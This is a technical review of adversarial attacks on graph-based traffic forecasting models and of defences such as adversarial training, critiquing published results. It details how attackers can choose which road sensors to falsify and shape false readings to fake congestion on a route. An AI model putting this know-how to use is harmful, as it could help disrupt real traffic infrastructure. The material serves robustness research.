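Papers that introduce a new architecture sometimes add a short robustness test. *Multi-Grained Temporal-Spatial Graph Learning for Stable Traffic Flow Forecasting* includes one for TSFusion, which combines a graph convolution for nearby sensors with an attention mechanism that can link any two sensors. The paper plots the model's errors under adversarial attack and concludes that combining local and global patterns improves robustness "to some extent".

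This is weak evidence about the architecture. The description omits the attack, its budget, and whether the researchers computed a separate perturbation for each model. If they computed all the perturbations on one model, that model is at a disadvantage, because attacks usually weaken when transferred to another model.

A model may also have a lower error under attack simply because its error was lower on clean data. On PeMSD4, TSFusion's mean absolute error for forecasts 15 minutes ahead was 8.59 vehicles per five minutes, compared with 8.78 for a transformer-based competitor, 9.01 for STGCN and 9.03 for DCRNN. The plot would need to show how much each model's error rose under attack.

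The paper also shows how uncertain such small differences are. It reports an error of 8.59 for TSFusion in its comparison of architectures, but 8.35 for the full model in its test of TSFusion's components, on the same dataset and at the same horizon. This gap of 0.24 is larger than TSFusion's lead of 0.19 over the transformer.

### What a fair comparison would need

The models should be similar in size, but equal parameter counts are hard to achieve and can introduce a new bias. ST-ResNet-2 has about 156,000 parameters with its original 64 filters. T-GCN-(5,5) has only a few hundred if all cells share the same weights, as in the original design. Each unit in the MLP's first hidden layer has 12,288 weights, so an MLP with 156,000 parameters could be only about ten units wide. Its forecasts would vary in only ten dimensions, and an attack could reach hardly any target. It is better to train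 each architecture in several sizes, plot robustness against clean error, and compare equally accurate models.

Each size needs several training runs with different random seeds. Suppose a tester trains five T-GCNs and five ST-ResNets, and every T-GCN is harder to steer than every ST-ResNet. If the architectures were equally robust, this would happen by chance in one of 252 experiments. With three runs of each, it would happen in one of 20, and with a single run of each, in one of two.

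The targets should be states that all the models can produce. Recorded states from other days work well because each model forecasts them to within its usual error when given the matching input window. If an attacked forecast remains far from its target, the tester can then attribute the gap to the perturbation budget or the search. The test needs several targets, some busier and some quieter than the true state, because a model whose forecasts are easy to raise may have forecasts that are hard to lower.

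Testing the architectures on more than one city would show whether their ranking depends on Beijing. Zhang, Zheng and Qi also tested their original ST-ResNet on bicycle trips in New York, using a much smaller grid of 16 by 8 cells. With two residual units, a central cell's receptive field covers most of this grid, so any advantage ST-ResNet has over an MLP because of its limited receptive field should shrink.

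## Attacking road-sensor networks through a few sensors

An attacker would have to control hundreds of detectors to falsify every reading in a road network. Controlling a few may be enough to disrupt its forecasts, because graph-based models mix each sensor's readings with those of other sensors. Anyone testing such an attack has to choose which sensors it may change and restrict PGD to those.

### How one false reading spreads

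Suppose that on a straight road, a graph convolution gives a weight of one half to each sensor's own value and one quarter to the value of each of its two neighbours. If an attacker raises one reading by 20 mph, the first layer raises the value by 10 mph at that sensor and 5 mph at each neighbour. After a second layer, the increases are 7.5 mph at the sensor, 5 mph at each neighbour and 1.25 mph at each sensor two links away.

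Zhu and colleagues derive a limit on how far this can move the forecast for sensor $i$. If $\hat{A}$ holds the link weights and $u_{hk}$ is the change to reading $k$ of sensor $h$, the squared change in the forecast satisfies

$$\phi_i \le M W^{L} \sum_k \Big(\sum_h (\hat{A}^{L})_{ih}\,|u_{hk}|\Big)^2$$

Here $L$ is the number of graph layers, and $M$ and $W$ limit how strongly the output function and the layers' weights can amplify a change. The entry $(\hat{A}^{L})_{ih}$ is zero if the two sensors are more than $L$ links apart, so a false reading cannot affect sensors farther away. Zhu and colleagues say most such forecasters have at most three layers. When they attacked single sensors, the effect was mostly limited to the attacked sensor and those up to two links away, so they advise attacking sensors scattered across the network.

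Graph WaveNet is an exception. Wu and colleagues use eight layers, each of which mixes readings up to two road links away, for a total reach of 16 links. Its learned graph reaches even further. They say the ReLU function removes weak links from this graph, but the SoftMax that follows turns each zero into a positive weight, because $e^0 = 1$. Every sensor can therefore influence every other sensor within one layer, though often only slightly. They also found that some sensors, including one near the intersection of several main roads in Los Angeles, had strong learned links to most others.

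A false reading can also reach farther when a model feeds each forecast back in to make the next one. It can travel $L$ links per step, or $3L$ links in a forecast three steps (15 minutes) ahead.

### Scoring the sensors and masking PGD

Liu, Liu and Jiang choose the sensors with a gradient and then run PGD on those sensors only. In the grey-box version, the attack works as follows:

1. Estimate the latest readings and build the substitute label described earlier, which is the model's own forecast plus a little noise.
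2. Run ordinary PGD on all sensors.
3. Compute the derivative of the loss with respect to every reading, and average it over a batch of 64 windows.
4. Set negative averages to zero. A sensor's score is the square root of the sum of its 12 squared values.
5. Select the 10% of sensors with the highest scores, which is about 32 of the 325 on PEMS-BAY.
6. Start again from the unperturbed readings and run PGD with a mask that lets only the selected sensors change.

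The mask is a diagonal matrix $S_t$ with a 1 for each selected sensor and a 0 for every other one:

$$X^{(i)} = \mathrm{clip}_{\varepsilon}\big(X^{(i-1)} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla L \cdot S_t)\big)$$

The attack sets the gradient to zero at the sensors it doesn't select, so its sign is also zero and their readings don't change. Each selected sensor's reading changes by the full step $\alpha$, however small its gradient is.

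The scoring rule sets negative values to zero, so it ignores sensors whose readings the attacker should lower. A sensor with a derivative of −5 for all 12 readings scores 0, while one with +1 scores 3.5, although lowering the speeds at the first would do five times as much damage as raising them at the second. Using absolute values would avoid this. Averaging over a batch can also hide an influential sensor if its derivative changes sign between windows, because the values cancel out. Liu, Liu and Jiang found that very large batches weakened the attack, and suggested that averaging smooths the gradient too much.

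Choosing sensors from a batch of 64 windows also makes the attack harder to run live. If the windows are in time order, they span more than five hours, so the choice of sensors for the first window depends on readings that do not exist yet. An attacker could use the previous 64 windows instead. When the selected sensors change, the same past reading can appear altered in one window and genuine in the next, which a consistency check would catch.

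### Selection adds little on Graph WaveNet

The main experiments attack Graph WaveNet with ε = 0.5 and five steps of size 0.1. The table gives the MAE on PEMS-BAY in mph. PageRank is higher for sensors linked to other well-linked sensors, betweenness is higher for sensors on many shortest paths, and degree is the number of links a sensor has.

| How the sensors were chosen | White-box | Grey-box | Black-box |
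|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 2.03 | 1.98 | 1.98 |
| At random | 6.15 | 4.99 | 4.24 |
| PageRank | 6.16 | 4.86 | 4.47 |
| Betweenness | 6.17 | 5.16 | 4.49 |
| Degree | 6.15 | 4.91 | 4.36 |
| Gradient score | 6.47 | 6.13 | 4.56 |

In the white-box test, attacking random sensors raised the error 93% as much as attacking selected ones. Selection appears to matter much more in the grey-box test, where the error was 4.99 with random sensors and 6.13 with selected ones, but the grey-box attacks also differ in other ways.

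An ablation (a test that removes one part of the method at a time) separates the effects. One version masks PGD at every step, while the other computes a perturbation for all sensors and applies only the part that belongs to the chosen ones:

| MAE in mph, grey-box | Random sensors | Selected sensors |
|---|---|---|
| Perturbation computed for all sensors | 4.99 | 4.60 |
| Perturbation computed for the chosen sensors only | 5.90 | 6.13 |

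Most of the gain came from the mask. With masked PGD, selecting the sensors added only 0.23 mph, and without the mask, attacking selected sensors worked less well than attacking random ones. The white-box comparison is fairer because, according to the appendix, all its attacks used masked PGD.

The mask helps because the best change to one sensor depends on the changes to the others. Suppose a forecast is 2 mph too low, and an attack on all sensors raises it by 20 mph through a sensor outside the chosen set. The forecast is now 18 mph too high, so following the gradient means changing a chosen sensor to raise it by another 5 mph. If the attacker can alter only the chosen sensor, that change leaves the forecast 3 mph too high, while lowering the forecast by 5 mph would have made it 7 mph too low. A tester who limits an attack to a few sensors should therefore apply the limit while computing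 the perturbation.

### Selection can matter more on other architectures

The appendix repeats the grey-box attack on three other graph-based forecasters, again on PEMS-BAY:

| Model | No attack | Random sensors | PageRank | Gradient score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STGCN | 2.83 | 5.79 | 9.61 | 9.34 |
| ASTGCN | 2.36 | 5.23 | 5.26 | 5.26 |
| MTGNN | 2.15 | 5.47 | 4.80 | 14.96 |

The choice of sensors made almost no difference on ASTGCN, which uses attention over space and time. On STGCN, which uses a fixed road graph, choosing sensors by PageRank worked slightly better than choosing them by the gradient score and required no access to the model. Adding momentum to the attack raised the error further, to 10.26.

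The gradient score clearly outperforms the other selection methods only on MTGNN, where the error reached almost seven times its clean value. MTGNN learns its graph from data, so its most influential sensors need not be well connected on the map, which would explain why PageRank did worse than random selection. But Graph WaveNet also learns part of its graph, and selecting sensors added little there. The mask probably also explains part of the gap on MTGNN, since the random and PageRank attacks seem to have run without it.

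### How much of the damage is at the attacked sensors

A high network-wide error doesn't show that the damage has spread. If 10% of the sensors report false speeds and the model simply continues them, the average error rises even though every other forecast is still correct. The published figures allow a rough check. If $\Delta$ is the shift in a forecast value caused by the attack, the ratio

$$s = \frac{(\text{mean of } |\Delta|)^2}{\text{mean of } \Delta^2}$$

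equals the share of shifted forecasts when those forecasts all move by the same amount and the rest don't move. It gives little weight to small shifts. The table applies it to the grey-box attack on Graph WaveNet:

| Minutes ahead | Clean MAE | MAE, random sensors | MAE, selected sensors | Share $s$ for selected sensors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.95 | 3.79 | 3.95 | 9% |
| 10 | 1.14 | 4.23 | 4.29 | 9% |
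| 15 | 1.27 | 3.61 | 3.60 | 10% |
| 30 | 1.62 | 3.43 | 4.66 | 21% |
| 45 | 1.89 | 3.68 | 5.29 | 24% |
| 60 | 1.98 | 4.99 | 6.13 | 28% |

The result for forecasts five minutes ahead matches what would happen if 9% of the values had moved by about 35 mph. The attack controlled 10% of the sensors and could change their readings by half the speed scale. So most of the damage at short horizons was probably at the falsified sensors, and a model that just repeats the last reading would have failed in a similar way. The damage seems to spread to other sensors only from about 30 minutes ahead, which is also when attacking the selected sensors starts to work clearly better than attacking random ones.

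On ASTGCN, $s$ is 9% even an hour ahead, which suggests that the changes hardly spread and explains why the attacker's choice of sensors did not matter. On MTGNN, $s$ is 46% with the selected sensors.

Reporting the error separately for altered and unaltered sensors would answer the question directly. Liu, Liu and Jiang do this only for an illustration with randomly chosen sensors. In the morning peak, accuracy fell by 60.4% at the attacked sensors and by up to 47.23% at their neighbours. If they calculated these percentages in the same way as their headline figure, the error rose to about 2.5 times its clean value at the attacked sensors and up to about 1.9 times at their neighbours.

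### Los Angeles, and attacks through a substitute model

The attack was much weaker on METR-LA, where it raised the MAE from 6.35 to 7.72 mph. All four simpler ways of choosing sensors raised it slightly more, to between 7.86 and 7.90 mph, and the momentum version raised it to 7.94 mph.

The missing readings stored as zeros may explain both the high clean error and part of the attack's weakness. Wu and colleagues, who leave such readings out, report a clean error of 3.53 for the same architecture an hour ahead. If about 5% of the readings were false zeros, that would be enough to explain the difference between the two papers. On PEMS-BAY, their clean errors are almost the same, at 1.98 and 1.95. But false zeros can't be the only reason the attack looks weak, because it also shifted the forecasts only half as far as on PEMS-BAY, and that shift is calculated without the recorded future readings.

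In the black-box test, the attacker computed the perturbation on another forecaster, STAWNET, and applied it to Graph WaveNet. The MAE rose by 2.59 mph, or 62% of the increase in the grey-box test. This may overstate what an outsider could achieve, because both models build on WaveNet, a convolutional network for sequences, and the attacker still sees every sensor's readings. *Revisiting the Adversarial Robustness of Graph-Based Traffic Forecasting* also tests transfer from a substitute with a different architecture, but its attacker sees only some of the sensors and has to estimate the other readings by interpolating over the road graph.

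### Why the theoretical ceiling is so loose

The bound of Liu, Liu and Jiang, given earlier, limits the squared change in the model's output to

$$(\lambda\beta C)^{2L}\,\varepsilon^2\,\eta$$

The upper bound depends far more on the number of neighbours $C$ and the number of layers $L$ than on the budget ε and the number of altered sensors $\eta$, because each layer in the proof multiplies the bound by $C^2$. One factor of $C$ comes from summing the changes at up to $C$ neighbours, and the other from counting each sensor once for every neighbour that uses it.

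For Graph WaveNet's eight layers, with 32 altered sensors, ε = 0.5 and λ = β = 1, the ceiling is about $3 \times 10^{14}$ if each sensor has seven neighbours, roughly the average in the PEMS-BAY road graph. It rises to about $10^{41}$ with the learned graph, which links all 325 sensors. Both values are far above the measured change, which was about 50 to 75 in the same units, assuming that the speed scale ends somewhere between 70 and 85 mph.

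The main reason is that the proof lets every link have a weight of 1. In many of these models, the weights a sensor gives to its neighbours sum to 1, so a sensor with more neighbours gives less weight to each. With that assumption, the ceiling becomes

$$(\lambda^2\beta^2 c)^{L}\,\varepsilon^2\,\eta$$

where $c$ is the largest total weight that any one sensor has in the others' mixes. If λ, β and $c$ are all 1, this is 8 for any number of layers, or 96 if each of the 12 readings has its own limit. That this is so close to the measured change is partly luck, because a sensor that influences most of the network has a $c$ well above 1. The proof also covers only a plain stack of graph convolutions, while Graph WaveNet has gates, shortcut connections and convolutions over time as well.

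The older inequality from Zhu and colleagues is more useful for choosing sensors because it keeps the individual link weights and so shows which sensors can affect which forecasts.

### The dip in the budget curve

Liu, Liu and Jiang varied ε from 0 to 0.9 on PEMS-BAY, and the root-mean-square error rose at first and then fell slightly. They suggest that clipping to the ε range makes the perturbations less diverse.

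The attack takes five steps of 0.1, so it can change each input value by at most 0.5, and clipping to a larger ε has no effect. The curve should therefore be almost flat above ε = 0.5, and clipping cannot explain a dip there. Only the noise in the substitute label still grows with ε. More noise moves the reference further from the clean forecast, which could change the direction of some steps and cause the dip. The dip could also be chance, since the plot doesn't show how much results vary between runs.

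At the other end of the curve, the steps are too large. With ε = 0.05, the first step of 0.1 already takes each reading to the edge of its range, and any later change in the gradient's sign sends it to the opposite edge. Setting the step to a fixed multiple of ε/5 would solve both problems, and holding the label noise constant would leave ε as the only quantity that varies.

They also varied the share of attacked sensors from 0 to 40%. Their selection method had its largest advantage when the attack could change only a few sensors, probably because any two selections overlap more as they include more sensors.

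### Falsifying a single sensor

Liu, Miranda-Moreno and Sun limit the attacker to one sensor, which could be influenced by driving past it in a particular way or by faking its transmissions. Their attack does not need the future speeds. Its target is the "opposite" of the current traffic: the highest speed in the dataset for every sensor that is now slower than average, and the lowest for every other sensor.

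To find the most damaging sensor, the method first computes one constant change for each sensor in the network. It then applies these changes one sensor at a time and counts the forecasts that end up wrong by more than 5 km/h. A genetic algorithm, which repeatedly combines the positions of good candidates to propose new ones, avoids testing every sensor. On a network of 200 detectors, it took 1,104 seconds and found the same sensor as an exhaustive search, which took 1,795 seconds. The time saved hardly matters for a network of this size. Both searches rely on changes computed for all sensors together, so neither shows that attacking this sensor alone does the most damage. Showing that would require running the final attack on each of the 200 sensors.

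The search for the sensor needs no gradients, but they then optimise the sensor's perturbation on the target model itself, so the attack as a whole is white-box, as they describe it. A penalty keeps each change below 15 km/h, since speed variations of that size are common in the data.

The table gives the relative rise in the mean absolute percentage error (MAPE), 15 minutes ahead:

| Attack | STGCN | DCRNN | Graph WaveNet |
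|---|---|---|---|
| Optimised change at the chosen sensor | 15.2% | 16.7% | 15.5% |
| Random noise at the same sensor | 1.7% | 2.3% | 2.1% |
| Optimised change at the sensor with most neighbours | 4.5% | 4.7% | 5.7% |
| FGSM on all sensors, 2 km/h | 15.4% | 15.6% | 16.2% |
| FGSM on all sensors, 3 km/h | 27.3% | 24.4% | 25.8% |

The optimised change did seven to nine times as much damage as Gaussian noise of a similar scale at the same sensor, which is good evidence that the exact pattern of false readings matters. Liu, Liu and Jiang did not include this noise baseline in their tests.

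The damage is still modest for most drivers. In tests by Wu and colleagues, STGCN had a MAPE of 2.90% on PEMS-BAY, and a 15% rise would take it to about 3.3%. At 60 mph, that adds less than 0.3 mph to the average error. But the damage spreads beyond the attacked sensor, and error rose by more than 30% at between 17 and 22 of the 200 sensors. An extra error of 15 km/h at 100 km/h in the attacked sensor's own forecast would raise the network-wide MAPE by only 0.075 percentage points, less than a fifth of the total rise.

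In a separate test on 100 Los Angeles detectors, perturbations of up to 5 km/h raised the error by at least 5% at 42 to 51 of them, depending on the model. With perturbations of up to 20 km/h, the number was 88 to 91.

The sensor with the most neighbours was a poor choice of target. Liu, Miranda-Moreno and Sun suggest that a sensor's neighbours make it more robust, because the model averages over all of them. *Revisiting the Adversarial Robustness of Graph-Based Traffic Forecasting* gives a similar explanation for why every attack did more damage on PeMS-D4, where sensors have fewer redundant neighbours.

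### Attacking with queries instead of gradients

Zhu and colleagues assume an attacker who can only submit inputs to the model and read its forecasts. He estimates the gradient with simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation (SPSA). At each iteration, he randomly chooses +1 or −1 for every reading he controls, collects these numbers in $\Delta$, and runs the model twice:

$$\hat{g}_i = \frac{\Phi(U + c\Delta) - \Phi(U - c\Delta)}{2c\,\Delta_i}$$

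$U$ is the current perturbation, $c$ is a small number and $\Phi$ is the effect the attacker wants to maximise. In the experiments, $\Phi$ is the signed change in the predicted speeds, and the aim is to make the model predict false congestion. Using the signed change avoids the zero gradient that a squared distance from the clean forecast would have at the start.

Two queries give an estimate for every reading at once, but a noisy one. If $\Phi$ is linear with weights $w_i$,

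$$\hat{g}_i = w_i + \sum_{j \ne i} w_j\,\frac{\Delta_j}{\Delta_i}$$

The sum is noise, and with ten sensors and 12 readings from each, it is typically about 11 times as large as $w_i$. The attacker would have to average about 120 estimates, or 240 queries, to reduce the noise to the size of $w_i$, while one backward pass gives all 120 derivatives exactly.

To choose the sensors, Zhu and colleagues run 100 iterations on the whole network, divide each sensor's estimated influence by the cost of attacking it, and pick the best value for money until the budget runs out. The cost is the sensor's number of links, and the main comparison allows a total of 50. They then run up to 30,000 iterations on the chosen sensors. The table shows the average change in the predicted speed over the whole network, in km/h:

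| How the sensors were chosen | Los Angeles: ST-GCN | T-GCN | A3T-GCN | Hong Kong: ST-GCN | T-GCN | A3T-GCN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most links | 0.74 | 0.65 | 0.64 | 5.30 | 3.64 | 4.22 |
| At random | 1.06 | 1.31 | 1.86 | 14.61 | 8.74 | 20.42 |
| PageRank per unit of cost | 4.74 | 3.69 | 5.06 | 22.63 | 12.99 | 34.47 |
| Estimated influence per unit of cost | 5.46 | 4.36 | 12.74 | 23.34 | 12.21 | 32.86 |

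The choice of sensors matters far more here than in the white-box test on Graph WaveNet. In Los Angeles, selecting sensors made the attack three to seven times as strong as picking them at random. But much of this advantage probably comes from the sensors' prices. An attacker who picks expensive, well-connected sensors can afford only a few, whereas Liu, Liu and Jiang give every method the same number of sensors.

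Zhu and colleagues conclude that forecasts for Hong Kong are more vulnerable, perhaps because its traffic changes so much during the day. The comparison is not a fair one. The average sensor has 14 links in Los Angeles and two in Hong Kong, so at average prices a budget of 50 buys fewer than four of the 207 sensors in Los Angeles but 25 of the 179 roads in Hong Kong. (They also give the average speed in Los Angeles as 58 km/h. The dataset is in mph, so the Los Angeles figures may be too.)

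The limits on each reading are very loose. The attacker can lower any speed to zero or raise it by half, so these results provide little evidence about the effects of small perturbations.

They also trained the models with dropout, which randomly removes part of the input during training, and with two variants that remove sensors or links. Dropout weakened their own attack in three of six cases. In one of these, A3T-GCN in Los Angeles, accuracy without an attack also fell from 89% to 73%. Removing links made A3T-GCN much worse in Hong Kong, where the attack changed the predicted speeds by 231% on average. If the speeds fell, as the attack intended, many forecasts must have been negative, and a simple output check would have rejected them. The 2024 journal version extends the experiments to four cities.

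A query attack doesn't require the model's weights, but the attacker must be able to submit invented inputs. At 30,000 iterations, it makes 60,000 queries. This is feasible for an attacker with a copy of the model or access to an open interface. An attacker who can only falsify live sensors gets one query every five minutes and would need about 208 days, by which time the traffic would have changed completely. If the attacker can run the model himself, computing gradients directly saves computation and avoids the noise of estimating them from queries. None of these papers runs PGD and SPSA on the same sensors with the same limits, so it is still unknown how much more damage exact gradients cause.

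## Training on attacks and re-testing the defended model

Adversarial training is the most common defence for traffic forecasters. It uses an attack to alter inputs during training and adjusts the model's parameters to reduce its error on them. The defended model then needs a new test, because it is most likely to withstand the attack it was trained on.

### An attack inside the training loop

Ordinary training minimises the average error on recorded windows. Adversarial training minimises the average error after an attacker has done his worst to each window:

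$$\min_\theta \sum_t\ \max_{\|\delta_t\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L\big(F_\theta(x_t+\delta_t),\ y_t\big)$$

For each batch of training windows, the procedure is:

1. Run PGD against the current model to find a damaging perturbation. The recorded future is available in training, so the attack can use it.
2. Hold the perturbation fixed and compute the forecast error on the altered windows.
3. Update the parameters to reduce that error.
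4. Compute new perturbations for the next batch, because the model has changed.

With five PGD steps, each update takes six forward and backward passes instead of one.

The linear law from earlier, $E(\varepsilon) = |r| + \varepsilon S$, where $S$ is the sum of the absolute weights, shows why adversarial training can make a model less accurate on clean data. Suppose that continuing the latest trend ($S = 3$) misses by 10 vehicles and repeating the last count ($S = 1$) misses by 15. The worst-case errors are $10 + 3\varepsilon$ and $15 + \varepsilon$, with ε in vehicles. When ε exceeds 2.5 vehicles, adversarial training leads the model to repeat the last count, because the trend is useful but easier to exploit. The clean error then rises from 10 to 15.

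### Results on PEMS-BAY

Liu, Liu and Jiang trained Graph WaveNet on perturbations of 10% of the sensors. Ordinary adversarial training chose these sensors at random, and a second version chose them by gradient score. A third, which they call Mixup, trained on a random mix of clean and attacked windows. The table gives the MAE in mph:

| Training | No attack | Random sensors | PageRank | Betweenness | Degree |
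|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 2.03 | 6.15 | 6.16 | 6.17 | 6.15 |
| Ordinary adversarial training | 2.12 | 2.54 | 2.55 | 2.57 | 2.54 |
| Mixup | 2.31 | 2.75 | 2.76 | 2.75 | 2.78 |
| Training on selected sensors | 2.09 | 2.47 | 2.45 | 2.45 | 2.45 |

Ordinary adversarial training removed about 90% of the error added by the random-sensor attack, but raised the error on clean data by 0.09 mph. The table omits the paper's strongest attack, which perturbs the sensors with the highest gradient scores and raised the undefended model's error to 6.47.

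Training on selected sensors looks slightly better than training on random ones, but the difference did not reappear in a later test by two of the same researchers. Liu, Zhang and Liu (2023) ran each experiment five times in *Robust Spatiotemporal Traffic Forecasting with Reinforced Dynamic Adversarial Training*. Under the random-sensor attack, both kinds of training gave an MAE of 2.19, with standard deviations of 0.12 to 0.15. The difference of 0.07 in the earlier table is well within that variation.

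### Letting a network choose the training sensors

Liu, Zhang and Liu found that training was more stable, and the model more robust, when they perturbed a random 10% of the sensors rather than 80%. They attribute the unstable training loss at 80% to overfitting. Drawing new sensors at random each time also worked better than always perturbing the same well-connected ones.

Their method, reinforced dynamic adversarial training (RDAT), trains a second network to choose the sensors. This policy network reads the recent traffic and picks one sensor at a time, taking its earlier picks into account, until it has chosen 10% of them. Its reward is the difference between two forecast errors:

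$$r = L(\text{policy's sensors perturbed}) - L(\text{baseline's sensors perturbed})$$

The baseline selects sensors by gradient score. Subtracting the baseline's error matters because the forecaster becomes more robust during training, so the raw error would fall even if the policy's choices were improving.

To save computation, the reward uses uniform random noise between −ε and ε instead of PGD. The policy therefore learns which sensors are sensitive to noise, and those need not be the sensors that help an attacker most. (As printed, the policy's loss would also make high-reward choices less likely when minimised, so anyone coding it should check the sign.)

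In the second stage, the policy stays fixed and the forecaster trains on PGD perturbations of the chosen sensors. Because the sensors keep changing, the forecaster can forget how to handle earlier ones. A second loss term reduces this by pulling each attacked forecast towards the forecast that the previous epoch's model makes from clean data:

$$L_{\text{total}} = \|F_\theta(x') - y\|^2 + 0.4\,\|F_\theta(x') - F_{\text{previous}}(x)\|^2$$

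The tests attacked 20% of the sensors, twice the share attacked in training. The table gives the MAE of Graph WaveNet, in mph for PEMS-BAY and vehicles per five minutes for PeMS-D4. The TRADES method trades off clean accuracy against robustness.

| Training | PEMS-BAY: clean | Random sensors | Selected sensors | PeMS-D4: clean | Random sensors | Selected sensors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 1.78 | 6.42 | 7.82 | 22.4 | 84.8 | 106.2 |
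| Ordinary adversarial training | 1.89 | 2.19 | 2.20 | 23.7 | 26.2 | 28.1 |
| TRADES | 1.82 | 2.36 | 2.94 | 22.2 | 30.1 | 37.2 |
| Training on selected sensors | 1.94 | 2.19 | 2.23 | 24.7 | 27.8 | 27.5 |
| RDAT | 1.80 | 2.02 | 2.09 | 24.4 | 25.7 | 27.5 |

Adversarial training of any kind provides most of the benefit. RDAT adds a little more on PEMS-BAY, but its lead on PeMS-D4 is smaller than the variation between runs.

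RDAT raises clean error only slightly on Graph WaveNet but much more on ASTGCN and STGCN. On PeMS-D4, the increase was 28% for ASTGCN, from 27.3 to 35.0 vehicles, and 23% for STGCN, from 27.9 to 34.3. Under the random-sensor attack, RDAT reduced ASTGCN's error from 111.9 to 57.2, which is still about twice the original clean error. It reduced STGCN's error from 88.6 to 41.5, but ordinary adversarial training reduced it slightly further, to 39.8.

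All these tests use Liu, Liu and Jiang's five-step attack, which reaches the full ε only where all five gradient signs agree. If training makes the signs flip more often, the attack gets weaker even if damaging perturbations still exist, so the tests need repeating with more steps and restarts.

### Pre-training before the attacks

In *SAFER-predictor* (2025), Liu, Jia and colleagues use a two-phase training method they call sparse adversarial training. They first train the forecaster on normal traffic, then fine-tune it with the min-max procedure on corrupted inputs. They report more stable forecasts with missing and noisy data, and derive an upper bound on the error at certain noise levels.

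This order also saves computation. If the first 90 of 100 training epochs use clean data and the last ten use a five-step attack, training takes as much computation as 150 ordinary epochs, compared with 600 if every epoch includes the attack.

It is less clear whether training on worst-case inputs helps with missing data. In the test mentioned earlier, *Multi-Grained Temporal-Spatial Graph Learning for Stable Traffic Flow Forecasting* set 10%, 30% or 50% of the sensor data to zero, and this training made no clear difference. Setting a sensor's reading to zero usually changes it much more than an attack is allowed to, so the fine-tuning probably has to include such dropouts.

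Adversarial training can also help some places more than others. In *Alleviating Performance Disparity in Adversarial Spatiotemporal Graph Learning Under Zero-Inflated Distribution*, Bai and colleagues studied data that is mostly zeros. Their method, MinGRE, reweights the gradients to reduce differences between classes of data, which they report makes performance more even and improves robustness. If a crowd-flow grid has many empty cells, a tester should therefore report the defended model's error separately for empty and busy cells.

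### An objection to the attacker in these tests

*Revisiting the Adversarial Robustness of Graph-Based Traffic Forecasting* argues that such results are reassuring mainly because the tests assume an unrealistic attacker. It is a preprint of 31 July 2026 by a single author, Qingzhao Zhang. In the tests above, the attacker controls a tenth or a fifth of the network, and the score is an average over every sensor. Zhang proposes a different attacker, defined in five ways:

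- Knowledge: he does not have the model, so he trains a substitute on public data or sends a limited number of queries.
- Control: he can falsify only a few sensors.
- Observation: he sees only some of the readings and estimates the rest from the road graph.
- Goal: he wants to change the forecast on one route, for example to send drivers away from it.
- Realism: he can report any speed the sensor could produce, but the false readings have to fit those around them and just before them.

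To support the last point, the paper cites research on electromagnetic interference as evidence that someone could fake or hide a vehicle at a loop detector without touching the detector. The objection applies well to the defence studies, but less well to the attack of Liu, Miranda-Moreno and Sun, which already limited the attacker to one detector and to speed changes below 15 km/h.

### Perturbations shaped like congestion

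The new attack lowers the forecast on a chosen route $S_t$ towards an invented jam speed, while keeping the false readings coherent:

$$\min_\delta\ \sum_{i \in S_t} L\big(F_i(x+\delta),\, y^{\text{jam}}\big) + 0.02\,\|\delta\|_1 + R_{\text{space}} + 0.3\,R_{\text{time}}$$

There is no ε. The term $\|\delta\|_1$ sums the absolute changes, which keeps the attack to a few readings. $R_{\text{time}}$ adds up the second differences described earlier, which penalise abrupt changes in speed. $R_{\text{space}}$ adds up how far each reading lies from the average of its neighbours.

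The spatial term favours wide slowdowns over isolated ones. On a straight road where every sensor reads 65 mph, lowering one reading by 20 mph puts that sensor 20 mph below its neighbours' average and each neighbour 10 mph above its own, for a penalty of 40. Lowering five sensors in a row by 20 mph gives the same penalty, because only the sensors at the two ends of the slowdown differ from their neighbours' average.

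By default, the attack runs for 40 steps and can alter five connected sensors along a route, plus every sensor one link away. These neighbors may well outnumber the five on the route, so the attacker needs access to more than "a few sensors".

The forecast error can be much larger than the change in the readings. In one example on PEMS-BAY, the attack lowered the readings along a route from 68.7 to 58.6 mph, and an undefended Graph WaveNet model forecast 31 mph when the true speed was 68.1 mph. Over five miles, that forecast implies a travel time of 9.7 minutes instead of 4.4.

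### How well adversarial training transfers

The table gives the MAE on the five-sensor route, in mph for PEMS-BAY and METR-LA and in vehicles per five minutes for PeMS-D4. The clean errors are from the undefended models. RDAT trained the model on norm-limited attacks, while the next defence in the table trained it on the congestion-shaped attack itself. VetTraffic is Zhang's defence, described below.

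| Model and data | Clean | No defence | RDAT | Trained on this attack | VetTraffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graph WaveNet, PEMS-BAY | 1.9 | 41.1 | 39.7 | 14.3 | 11.9 |
| Graph WaveNet, METR-LA | 4.0 | 30.5 | 28.5 | 29.3 | 26.6 |
| Graph WaveNet, PeMS-D4 | 6.2 | 61.5 | 77.2 | 36.5 | 32.2 |
| STGCN, PEMS-BAY | 2.1 | 47.3 | 45.5 | 13.7 | 12.6 |
| STGCN, METR-LA | 5.9 | 29.7 | 33.0 | 26.4 | 26.4 |
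| STGCN, PeMS-D4 | 7.1 | 64.8 | 65.9 | 26.6 | 19.9 |
| DCRNN, PEMS-BAY | 2.0 | 56.5 | 48.7 | 17.2 | 15.0 |
| DCRNN, METR-LA | 3.8 | 41.2 | 32.9 | 25.9 | 20.0 |
| DCRNN, PeMS-D4 | 6.2 | 102.5 | 74.7 | 26.2 | 24.2 |
| STTN, PEMS-BAY | 2.1 | 40.2 | 20.4 | 7.1 | 5.6 |
| STTN, METR-LA | 4.7 | 29.3 | 30.7 | 20.9 | 21.8 |
| STTN, PeMS-D4 | 6.5 | 36.9 | 13.6 | 17.5 | 17.2 |
| STAGGCN, PEMS-BAY | 2.1 | 76.4 | 72.0 | 34.2 | 27.1 |
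| STAGGCN, METR-LA | 6.5 | 105.0 | 97.2 | 59.3 | 50.0 |
| STAGGCN, PeMS-D4 | 6.3 | 137.2 | 145.0 | 32.8 | 32.4 |

RDAT helped only a little in most settings and increased the error in five of the 15. But it roughly halved STTN's error on PEMS-BAY and cut it by 63% on PeMS-D4, so Zhang's description of it as "nearly useless" against this attack is too strong. RDAT probably transferred poorly because it trained on changes of up to half the speed scale at scattered sensors. A model can become less sensitive to such jumps while remaining vulnerable to a smooth slowdown along a whole route.

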